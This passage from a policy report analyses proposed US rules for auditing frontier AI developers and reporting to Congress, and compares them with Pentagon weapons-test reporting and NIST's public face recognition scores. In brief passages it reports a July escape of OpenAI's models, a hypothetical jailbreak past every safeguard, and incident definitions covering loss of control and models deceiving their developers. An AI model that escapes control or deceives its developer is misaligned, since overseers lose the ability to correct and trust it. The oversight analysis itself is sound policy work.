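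The process would work like this:

1. The developer hires a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, with audits twice a year after that.
2. The developer gives the auditor the records, systems and staff access it reasonably needs, without redactions.
3. The auditor judges whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, then reports any failures and recommended fixes to the Center.
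4. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer tells the Center what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and includes the auditor's opinion on whether that is adequate.
5. If new information makes an earlier favorable finding wrong, the auditor sends the Center another report within seven days.

A developer that refuses access or misleads the Center could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The Center could refer cases to the attorney general but could not impose the penalty itself.

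This arrangement partly answers the Federation of American Scientists' complaint that companies pick their own testers. A developer would still choose its auditor, but only from a list of organizations that had shown their independence from the industry. The Center would have to revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be too dangerous. The safety standard is loose, though. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest auditors could disagree about that. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that parts of the industry objected to the audits and the demands for data.

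The draft would also require the Center to publish "periodic reports summarizing aggregate audit and assessment findings and the Center's responses thereto". Reporting the responses is valuable because it would show whether the government had acted on the findings. For example, the public could learn that four developers had failed to protect their models from theft, and that the Center had made two referrals to the attorney general in response. H.R. 9363 has no such requirement.

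But "periodic" could mean every three months or every three years. The Center's director could also redact whatever the director considers necessary to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety, without explaining the redactions. The public could not use FOIA to check the summary against the audits, because the draft exempts the audit reports and their supporting materials. The draft also contains the consent rule from H.R. 9363, and a developer or auditor might claim that this rule covers audit findings. A court would probably give priority to the specific duty to publish.

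Two yearly reports in the draft would help Congress more. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Center within 15 days, including theft of a model, loss of control over it and failures of the measures meant to reduce its risks. From January 2028, the director would send Congress and the president anonymous totals of these incidents each year. The director would also report each year on gaps in the Center's legal powers, which would give staff an official way to tell Congress when they had lacked the power to fix a problem. But these rules would expire three years after enactment, so Congress would get at most three reports of each kind if the draft became law in early 2027.

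The draft also includes a yearly report on the Center, much like the one in H.R. 9363, but the Center's director would submit it instead of the commerce secretary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also lists a GAO report on whether developers adequately protect model weights. That subject is closer to the Center's work than anything GAO would do under S. 3952, but the report would not examine how well the Center does its job.

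### Redactions with reasons

Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would have to publish a report on it, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer could remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It would have to describe the kind of material removed in each redaction, justify the removal, and keep the original for at least five years.

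Suppose a developer removes from its report the score on a test of whether its model can help someone make a toxin, and explains that the score would reveal which safeguard was weakest. Readers would still know that the developer had run the test and had a result. They could ask why a single percentage would help an attacker, and officials could later compare the explanation with the original report. If the developer had left out the test without saying so, readers would not know that a result was missing.

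The draft's weakness is that a company can justify every redaction by writing only "trade secret". The draft allows but does not require the commerce secretary to set standards for justifications, and it has no procedure for challenging a bad one. It is still a clear improvement on S. 3952, which lets a company call something confidential without giving any reason.

The draft's section on audits sets rules for redacting the public version of a developer's framework, but it also never requires a public version of the audit report, which looks like a drafting mistake. The public would get the developer's account of how it manages risk and the Center's occasional summary of all the audits, but not the auditor's view of that developer.

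### A shorter clause and a complaints channel

Obernolte had already backed a much shorter report on the Center that spring. Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), with Obernolte on April 27. It would require a yearly two-part report in which NIST's director summarizes the Center's budget and describes its goals, priorities and metrics. The Great American AI Act draft expanded this to seven items, including staffing gaps and new capabilities that affect security. H.R. 8516 also provides for a consortium, but NIST would report on its members' contributions only once, within two years.

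H.R. 8516 would require the least reporting on the Center, but its section on the Center would also add the least secrecy. That section creates no new FOIA exemption, so people could request the Center's records under the same rules as today, and it gives companies no right to block publication. Government agencies could not use what a company shares with the Center to regulate that company, but the company's existing duties to report to regulators would not change.

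The section would also require NIST to give employees, consortium members, outside researchers and the public a confidential and anonymous way to report breaches of its scientific integrity policies, which are meant to protect research from distortion. For example, an employee could report a superior for softening a test result. But the yearly report need not include the number of complaints or what NIST did about them, so Congress might never hear of a problem that several people had reported.

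### What the FRONTIER Act kept

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors describe the bill as part of the larger framework. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it supplies the text for one part of the June draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives oversight of auditors to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and does not mention the Center.

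| Earlier provision | What the FRONTIER Act does with it |
|---|---|
| Yearly report on consortium members (S. 3952) | Leaves it out |
| Yearly report on the Center (June draft and H.R. 8516) | Leaves it out |
| Licensed private auditors (June draft) | Keeps them, for "very large" developers |
| Official summaries of audit findings (June draft) | Leaves them out, but makes developers publish redacted audits |
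| Redactions with stated reasons (June draft) | Keeps them and extends them to audits |
| Yearly totals of safety incidents (June draft) | Keeps them, with a different definition of an incident |
| Yearly report on gaps in legal powers (June draft) | Leaves it out |

Over three years, a "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Its licensed auditor would report at least every six months, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would publish a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Readers would see findings about named companies, which the June draft's aggregate summaries would not provide, but they would lose the official account of what the government did in response.

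The bill would also let the attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, ask the under secretary to review redactions that seem too broad in the licensed auditors' reports. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the original in private. The bill does not specify what must happen if a redaction fails the review, but a developer that left it in place would risk a penalty for not publishing the report properly. Researchers and journalists, the people most likely to notice a suspicious gap, could not ask for a review.

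GAO would report every year on how many auditors there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. No other regular GAO review in these proposals deals directly with whether testers are free to criticize the companies they test. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing auditors instead of writing technical standards into law, which would soon be out of date. GAO's review is more important under this flexible approach because so much would depend on the auditors' judgment. The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first auditor, and the duty to hire one does not begin until a year after that.

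The new definition of an incident would change what Congress could learn from the yearly totals. In the June draft, any failure of a model's risk-reduction measures counted. The FRONTIER Act instead counts actual harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that got past every safeguard but harmed no one would probably have counted under the draft but would not count under the bill. But developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

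Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said that the July escape of OpenAI's models was the sort of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under her bill, OpenAI would have reported the escape confidentially, and Congress would have received it months later as part of an anonymous total.

The bill is much stricter about emergencies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to send four congressional committees the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment within three days. The notice would be unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary. The secretary would also report to the committees at least twice a year on how the department had used the power.

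A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The secretary would not have to publish it, but would have to publish any final order and any decision to lift an order early, and explain each redaction. In June 2026, restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under these rules, Congress would have known the official grounds within three days, and the public would have seen the decision to lift the restrictions. However, the rules would apply only when the government cites an imminent catastrophic risk, so the department might have avoided them by relying on export controls, as it did in June.

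### Progress in Congress

None of these proposals has become law. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Young introduced it, and H.R. 8516 went to the House Science Committee and six other committees. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft when its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and the House Science Committee also has a claim to jurisdiction over parts of it. Kelley's (2026) *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* reported on August 24 that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems after the OpenAI escape, which also involved the AI company Hugging Face. Each of these bills, like H.R. 9363, will lapse if it has not passed by January 3,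 2027.

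## Yearly reports from the Pentagon's weapons testing office

None of these bills would require the Center to report particular models' test results to Congress. The Pentagon has had a roughly similar duty since 1983. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and sends Congress a yearly program-by-program report. Until July 2026, anyone could read 25 years of these reports on the DOT&E website.

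### Why Congress created the office

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. It was responding to problems with the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun. American troops in Vietnam died with jammed M16s. The military had known about the jamming but did not fix it in its rush to get the rifle to the troops, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The Sergeant York later did badly in its tests. Two members of Congress recalled this history in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

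Testers who work for the Army or Navy answer to leaders who may want a weapon in service quickly, and the manufacturer wants to sell it. The 1983 law therefore separated operational testing from developmental testing, which contractors often influence heavily, as the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* explains. In developmental tests, engineers compare prototypes with the contract's specifications, and the manufacturer may run the tests itself. In operational tests, typical troops use the finished design under conditions close to combat, and the manufacturer is not allowed to take part.

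A dispute over the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry, led to a further law. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the nonprofit watchdog Project on Government Oversight (POGO), describes how Air Force colonel James Burton struggled for years to get the Army to fire real antitank weapons at a Bradley carrying the fuel and ammunition it would have in combat. An empty vehicle can survive a hit that would make a loaded one explode, so a test on an empty Bradley would reveal little about the crew's chances. The Army eventually tested loaded Bradleys, and later versions had more armor and a liner to catch metal fragments.

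Congress made live-fire testing mandatory in 1986. POGO and Defense News both write that DOT&E became responsible for overseeing it that year, but the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* dates that responsibility to 1994.

### What the statute requires

PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reprints the current statute, section 139 of title 10. The president appoints the director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation". The president can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can see any Defense Department records needed for the job and is independent of the officials who buy weapons.

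The director writes the yearly report and must send it by January 31 to the secretary of defense, two under secretaries, the heads of the military departments and Congress, all at the same time. Simultaneous delivery makes it harder for a superior to change the finished report before Congress sees it, although a superior could still pressure the director earlier.

The report summarizes the previous fiscal year's operational and live-fire tests. It must also cover every case in which the Pentagon waived or departed from a testing requirement, the concerns this raised, and what officials are doing about them. A neighboring section of the U.S. Code also requires the status of each program's tests compared with its approved plan, so readers can learn about tests that were not carried out.

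The military departments can comment on the report but cannot block it. The director must ask for their comments and print them in an appendix. If a department misses the deadline, the director can issue the report anyway and note that the department's comments are missing.

If the director sends Congress a classified report, an unclassified version must go with it. The same rule applies to "controlled unclassified" reports, which contain material that is not secret but that officials restrict. The open version must be free of any such restrictions. Congress built up these rules over four decades:

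| Year | Change to the law |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Creates the office and the yearly report |
| 1994 | Adds live-fire tests, and requires an unclassified version of any classified report |
| 2002 | Adds the account of waived and altered tests |
| 2016 | Sets the January 31 deadline, but ends the duty after the 2021 report |
| 2019–2021 | Extends the duty twice, then removes the end date |
| 2022 | Requires the open version to be free of distribution controls |
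| 2025 | Makes the secretary request enough money for the office |

The statute has no minimum for what the open version must contain. A director could comply with a thin one.

The yearly report is only a summary. For each major program, the director writes a separate report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not buy more than a small first batch, often about 10% of the planned purchase, until Congress has that report. The original statute required the committees to get it in "precisely the same form" as the secretary did. Congress moved the rules on these reports to the neighboring section in 1989.

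### A rifle and a fighter jet

The XM7 is the Army's new infantry rifle, the first intended successor to the M16 family. It fires a larger cartridge and has a computerized sight, the XM157. POGO quotes the DOT&E annual report that was current in 2025, which found that the rifle with its sight had "a low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission" without a critical failure.

Readers learned which rifle and sight the office had tested, how long the mission was, and that the rifle had done badly. But "low" could mean 40% or 5%, and the sentence does not identify the part that failed. An enemy would learn that some of these rifles break down, but not how to cause a breakdown. A member of Congress would know enough to ask the Army for the percentage and a repair plan.

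Despite this finding, DOT&E dropped the XM7 from its list for operational testing in August 2025 and kept only the live-fire tests. POGO objected that a soldier with an XM7 carries 140 rounds, compared with 210 for the older M4, so only a realistic test could show whether a squad would fight better with the new rifle. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still included an entry of about four pages on the program.

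Far more about the F-35 fighter jet stayed secret. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* describes a highly classified DOT&E report on the jet's first operational tests. Members of the two armed services committees could see the report only briefly, and the Pentagon approved full production about a month after it came out. POGO later obtained a heavily redacted copy under FOIA, which still revealed many deficiencies.

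Congress technically had the F-35 report before the decision, as the law requires. But a committee can't do much with a long technical document it sees only briefly, and its members could not discuss the details in public. A classified annex on AI models would have the same weakness unless cleared staff could keep and study it.

### Whether the reports changed weapons

In 1988, GAO's *Weapons Testing* examined DOT&E's oversight of six weapons systems and found that it had some effect on the testing but "minimal impact on major production decisions". By 1997 GAO was more positive, calling the office's independence, and its resulting authority to report directly to Congress, the foundation of its effectiveness. GAO also described how the office approved test plans in advance and called for more tests when a weapon had not been shown to work.

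The Pentagon and the weapons industry have often complained that operational testing is slow and expensive. According to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again*, GAO concluded in 1997 that operational testing saves time and money. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) reports a later GAO finding that the testing causes no significant delays or cost increases in major programs. These findings support independent testing, but they do not separate the effect of testing from that of publishing the results.

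Defense News says POGO's 2025 analysis shows that DOT&E's reports have been effective. The analysis is good evidence for realistic tests but weaker evidence for the reports. Live-fire testing improved the Bradley, but Burton forced that testing years before DOT&E oversaw such tests. The F-35 went into full production despite its deficiencies, and the XM7 got less testing after a bad result. POGO acknowledges that the secretary can go ahead with a flawed weapon and Congress can pay for it. It claims a more modest benefit for the reports, which is that they give voters and taxpayers some insight into these decisions.

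Attempts to weaken the office are some indirect evidence that it has an effect. Responsible Statecraft recounts a failed attempt by the industry's allies in Congress to abolish DOT&E in the defense bill for 1996. A later proposal, also unsuccessful, would have required the office to ensure that its work did not "unnecessarily impede" weapons programs. Winslow Wheeler, a former Senate and GAO analyst, told the magazine that advocates of a weapon get angry when the public learns of its flaws and the money stops. The office's opponents may, however, have objected more to the tests than to the reports.

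### How the public record shrank

In 2018 POGO wrote to the director about claims that the office might issue its annual report only in classified form, which the office denied. Under the Biden administration, DOT&E moved to mark its reports as controlled unclassified information, which would have kept them from the public. Responsible Statecraft reports that the office dropped the plan after a public backlash. In December 2022 Congress required a version without such controls.

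That did not settle how much the public version would contain. Wheeler thinks the reports had already become much less critical before 2026. He said that under two earlier directors, Tom Christie and Mike Gilmore, readers could tell which weapons were winners and which were losers, but now they mostly cannot.

The largest cut came on May 27, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by statute. The order reduced its staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%, and Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to GAO findings cited in the letter from Warren's office. DOT&E's positions later rose from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, based on adding up a breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

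DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. (POGO's lower figures, 251 and 152, count only programs marked for operational testing.) The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. They also lacked access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months. GAO warned of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Even under generous publication rules, the yearly reports cannot include flaws that nobody tested for.

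Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, a standard that is hard to enforce. It also barred cuts to seven of the office's testing programs through September 2027, unless the secretary first explained them to Congress. The administration nevertheless proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft.

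The annual report for fiscal 2025 appeared in March 2026, after the January deadline, and was still public that spring. Despite the cuts, it ran to more than 340 pages and covered dozens of named programs.

### The removal of the reports

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to all its annual reports (POGO 2026) and moved the collection to a restricted network. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card for military, government and contractor personnel that requires an FBI background check. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing a Bloomberg story, reports that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. The statute makes the director independent of the officials who buy weapons so that those officials cannot hide bad results, but this offers much less protection if the director wants to hide the reports.

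The Pentagon's explanation in August was that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered unclassified facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses. This concern has some merit, because harmless facts can become sensitive in combination and AI has made them easier to combine. With 25 years of reports, a foreign analyst could work out which weaknesses the services tend to leave unfixed.

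But this is a poor reason to remove the old reports, because foreign governments had years to download them. The files were still at their old addresses on August 17, and POGO has since put together its own public archive. The argument is stronger for future reports, which no adversary has yet. But the director could still classify the few details that make a combination dangerous and publish the rest, which is how the statute is meant to work.

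The removal may also be illegal. Section 139 requires an open version for Congress but does not mention a website. POGO points to another statute that requires the Pentagon to post its mandated reports on a public website, and sees no obvious way that a general wish for better security could override it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth their letter on August 12. They asked him to restore the reports, reverse the cuts and answer 26 questions by August 26, including what analysis the removal was based on. When POGO published its archive on August 31, the menu of annual reports was still missing from DOT&E's site. An official had declined to say whether future reports would appear only on the restricted network.

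The annual defense bill may go further than the letter. In June, the heading of section 212 in the House version covered only DOT&E's deputy directors, according to BillSponsor. The compromise text that the House printed on December 8 adds "availability of annual reports" to the heading, so negotiators evidently took up the issue after the removal. The next report is due on January 31, 2027. Whether the Pentagon publishes it will show if public reporting has ended or if only the old reports were removed from public view.

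In July the Pentagon also blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 by labeling it controlled unclassified information, according to Responsible Statecraft. So outside audits can't always replace the reports an agency stops publishing.

### What an AI center could borrow

Several of DOT&E's rules would work for the Center without giving it new power over companies. Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary would sign the yearly report. A rule like section 139 would instead require the Center's director to write the report and send it to the secretary and Congress on the same day. A rule requiring the president to explain a director's removal would have given Congress an official account of Collin Burns's departure in April 2026, but would not have prevented it.

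The appendix of comments is a fair alternative to a company veto. A developer that thought the Center had used a bad prompt or an outdated version of its model could say so in the same document, and readers could judge the complaint. The account of waived tests would be just as useful. If the Center planned five tests of a model and completed three because the developer gave it only a week, Congress would learn about the other two.

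A deadline tied to the end of the fiscal year would also help. In the earlier example of an AI agent that leaks passwords, the Center finds the flaw in September 2027, the last month of fiscal 2027. A report on DOT&E's schedule would reach Congress by the end of January 2028, about four months later, instead of in May. A weapon can stay in service for decades, so last year's finding usually remains relevant, but four months is still slow for AI because a developer may have replaced the model by the time Congress reads about it. The Center would need to warn people about urgent flaws separately from the report.

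DOT&E's access to information is much harder to copy. The Pentagon buys the weapons it tests, and the law gives the director access to the department's data and makes each program pay for its own tests. A contractor that dislikes the results can't withdraw its missile from testing and still expect a full production order, but an AI developer can leave its voluntary agreement with the Center and go on selling its model. The Center has access closer to DOT&E's when it tests open-weight models, which it can download freely.

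GAO raised the concern that the military services might be using faster purchasing routes to avoid compulsory operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 programs on one such route were on DOT&E's list. Developers that choose which models to offer the Center can avoid its tests even more easily.

The case for secrecy is also stronger for weapons. Unlike a released AI model, an American radar is hard for outsiders to obtain and examine, so an enemy may learn something new from a published test. Yet for 25 years the Pentagon published reports naming shortcomings in weapons that American troops were using. That makes it hard to defend a general halt to reports on commercial AI models, such as the one officials reportedly ordered in June 2026.

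The closest match to weapons testing would be testing AI that federal agencies buy for their own use. As the customer, the government could make the contract conditional on testing by the Center and a published summary of the results. A developer that refused would lose the sale.

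## Named results from NIST's voluntary face recognition tests

Developers of face recognition software don't have to submit it to NIST, the Center's parent agency, for testing, whereas a weapons maker must accept the Pentagon's tests to get a full production order. Hundreds of developers have submitted their software anyway, knowing that NIST would publish the scores under their names. Their record is useful evidence on whether companies stop volunteering when results are public, although face recognition is easier to test than a general AI model.

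### How the tests work

NIST ran the program as the Face Recognition Vendor Test from 1999 until July 2023, according to NIST's list of its face reports, and then split it in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that works out who is in a picture, and a sister program covers software that judges other things about a face, such as the person's age. In FRTE's one-to-one tests, the software checks whether two photos show the same person, as a passport gate does. In the one-to-many tests, it searches a large collection for a match, as police do with a picture of a suspect.

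Entry is free and open to developers anywhere. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* lists the steps for one of the tests. The developer signs a participation agreement, adapts its software to NIST's published interface, runs NIST's validation package, and sends NIST the encrypted result. NIST then runs the software as a "black box", without looking at how it works, on photos it keeps private, as NIST scientist Patrick Grother explained in *Face Recognition* (2026).

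NIST used to hold these tests every two to four years. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reports that companies asked for more frequent tests as the technology improved, and in 2017 NIST began accepting one-to-one software at any time. A developer may now submit a new version every four months. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the limit saves computing resources and slows developers who would otherwise tune their software to the hidden photos.

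### What a developer agrees to

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) sets the terms for the one-to-many tests. NIST kept its participation procedures when it renamed the program, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). Nobody may enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results online with the organization's name. A developer can withdraw without public disclosure only until NIST receives the software. After that, it cannot keep a bad score from being published.

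NIST must protect developers' software as proprietary business information, may not share it without written permission, and may use it only for the agreed test and to correct errors. Developers can quote their results in advertisements if they include NIST's website address and state that the results are not an endorsement.

The agreement also preserves existing law on NIST employees' communications with Congress and reports to an inspector general. Read literally, the confidentiality clause in S. 3952 would bar both, so it would benefit from a similar sentence.

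In its face recognition tests, NIST keeps the product secret but publishes the score, whereas the Center, also part of NIST, normally keeps both secret. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists "confidential sharing of evaluation results" as a feature of the Center's agreements with AI developers.

The terms of the face recognition tests leave a developer some room to look better than it is. The software it submits need not be on sale, so it could enter a prototype and sell customers something worse. NIST's summary table also lists only one algorithm per developer, so a poor older result eventually drops off the table. Buyers have to check that the version listed is the one they are being offered.

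In at least one exception to the rule on names, NIST's *CHEXIA-FACE 2016 Concept and API* allowed anonymous participation in a test on images related to child exploitation.

### Reading one entry

*FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by the developer Neurotechnology, gives figures from NIST's table as of October 19. In the test comparing visa photos with photos taken at a border crossing, the company's algorithm has a false non-match rate of 0.19% at a false match rate of 0.0001%.

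The algorithm turns each of two photos into a set of numbers and compares the sets to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photos as the same person. A false match occurs when the system accepts photos of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so neither rate means much without the other.

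In this test, NIST sets the threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, then measures how often it fails to match two photos of the same person. NIST compares only people of the same sex, because a man would seldom try to use a woman's passport, and this makes the test harder. At that threshold, the algorithm failed to match 0.19% of the genuine pairs. If 100,000 honest travelers used gates with this setting and similar photos, the algorithm would wrongly reject about 190 of them, while the median algorithm in the table would reject about 780.

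| Photos compared | False matches allowed | Neurotechnology's misses | Best competitor's misses | Median misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, head turned by 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
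| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The kiosk photos come from unattended machines, which often crop the face or catch it at an awkward angle. Neurotechnology's miss rate there is about 20 times its rate for visa and border photos, even though NIST allows ten times as many false matches. The median algorithm misses about one genuine pair in eight. An agency can see this before buying kiosk software, which it could not do from a single overall ranking.

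### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a study of how accuracy varied with age, sex and race. It tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photos of over 8 million people. Only the mugshots among them came with data on race, so for the other photos the study used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

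Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others, according to the announcement quoted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). In one-to-one matching, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. But the algorithms differed a great deal, and NIST found that the most equitable ones in one-to-many searches were also among the most accurate.

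Those algorithms are long out of date, and NIST has kept publishing on the subject. In 2022 it issued a report on ways to summarize such differences. Its *FRTE Demographics* has a running table of both kinds of error by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025. The one-to-many results page now lists false alarms and misses by sex and region of birth, according to later NIST slides.

The differences were still present in results Grother presented in June 2026 for one algorithm at a single fixed threshold, covering men aged 20 to 35. The false match rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550 across the regions of birth he highlighted. A buyer who saw only an average would not learn of this fifteenfold difference.

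### Whether publicity drove developers away

Named results do not appear to put companies off, even when they concern racial bias, a subject on which no company wants bad press. After the 2019 study of racial bias, the edition of the one-to-one report that NIST (2020) published in late March had added results for five new developers and seven returning ones since early January.

Participation also grew over the longer term. NIST's 2018 report on one-to-many searches covered 127 algorithms from 45 named developers, who received technical feedback from NIST between rounds. For the one-to-one tests, Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* counted 146 entries in August 2020, and its *Accura Scan reports strong face biometric accuracy results across NIST categories* counted 560 algorithms in February 2024. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1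 Verification* (2023) put the number of developers since 2017 at 267, and the company's October 2026 page puts the number in the table at 451.

These figures don't all count the same thing, and they don't fully agree. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* mentions only "more than 350" algorithms in March 2026. A table can also keep growing after some developers stop taking part, because their last entries remain listed. In 2018, for example, seven developers left the one-to-many tests while nine joined, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019).

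Companies that come back are better evidence, because they know what publication is like. The March 2026 update included new software from half a dozen returning developers and two newcomers. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that an Entrust algorithm had placed 289th in the comparison of visa and border photos. Entrust returned with a new version, which placed 178th in January. A NIST researcher told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that seeing a competitor do much better can send developers "back to the drawing board".

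Face recognition companies have kept volunteering for NIST's tests even though the results are public. Publicity may still keep some companies away, but this is harder to test because nobody has counted the developers who read the agreement and decided not to sign, and NIST has not run the same test with confidential results for comparison. If NIST was right in 2019 that a "substantial majority" of the industry took part, the number that stayed away can't be very large.

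### Why AI developers might behave differently

In return for the risk, face recognition companies can qualify for more contracts and, if they rank well, get free advertising. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and some buyers require one. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in a press release that it had come first in most of the one-to-many scenarios. An unknown company can win customers this way. OpenAI and Anthropic already have customers, and hardly any of them ask for a score from the Center.

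This is probably the most important difference, though the government could narrow it by making its own AI contracts conditional on published tests.

Face recognition is also a much narrower task than AI evaluation. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, and an international standard defines the error rates. An AI model can write software, give medical advice or help plan an attack, and experts disagree about how to test each of these abilities, let alone how to combine the results. The argument over DeepSeek V4 Pro was largely about which benchmarks the Center had chosen and how it had run the model. A developer has more reason to fear a public score if it thinks the test is unfair, so the Center should expect more resistance than NIST's face team gets. That fear is a reason to publish the method and the developer's objections along with the score.

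Security matters less for most face recognition results, because a criminal can learn almost nothing about how to fool a passport gate from a 0.19% miss rate. But NIST also tests software that detects "morphs", photos that blend two faces so that two people can share one passport. A published list of weak detectors could help a forger somewhat. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2018) still banned anonymous entry to that test too.

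The number of participating companies may matter more than any of this. If one of several hundred face recognition developers withdraws, NIST loses very little. If one of the five AI developers known to have signed agreements by May 2026 withdrew, the Center could lose early access to some of the world's most capable models. Each of these five developers therefore has more power to bargain over publication than any face recognition company.

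The Center also asks developers for more than NIST's face team does. The face team needs only a compiled program, while the Center sometimes gets internal documents and models without safeguards. The argument that companies will be less candid if they fear disclosure is mostly about these documents and models, and the face tests provide no evidence on it. The tests do support publishing named scores while keeping secret everything the developer handed over.

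### The AI Technology Evaluation program

NIST is now trying the same approach on AI models more generally. In July 2026, it announced a testing platform called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which belongs to its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to the Center (NIST, 2026). Outside organizations can supply a private data set and a task, or submit a model for testing.

The first three tests all use images. In one, a model reads measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. In another, it checks whether software has correctly identified variants in a human genome, and in the third it decides whether frames from a video show a public safety emergency. So far, AITE has not covered hacking, weapons or safeguards, the subjects that make the Center's results sensitive.

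Its publication policy is mostly clear. In its *AITE Overview*, NIST promises to post results for every submitted system, name the organization that submitted it, and update its summary reports at least once a year. According to the program's road map, NIST (2026), a leaderboard will also name each model and give its scores and their uncertainty. But the road map applies this to each "eligible" model without defining the word, so a large developer might be able to keep a poor result off the list.

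NIST will protect the models and data as controlled unclassified information but publish the results, according to its *FAQs*. The Pentagon has used the same label to withhold whole reports. The *FAQs* also warn readers not to expect a model to do as well on new tasks as it did on the tested ones, which is sensible with only three tests.

In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one entry, "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genome test was 56%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. NIST plans to accept only a "very limited number" of outside models in the first phase and hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it has set no fixed dates. NIST tests only what owners submit, so the leading AI companies can decline to take part. If they do take part and their names appear on the results, it will be much harder for them to argue that the Center has to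 keep its own scores confidential.

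## How the UK AI Security Institute reports on its work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Center's British counterpart, tests many of the same companies' models and also depends on their goodwill, but it publishes far more than the Center does. Its public list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, has about 40 items from the first ten months of 2026, including a critical evaluation of an OpenAI model. No statute requires UK AISI to publish any of them.

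### Legal position, money and access

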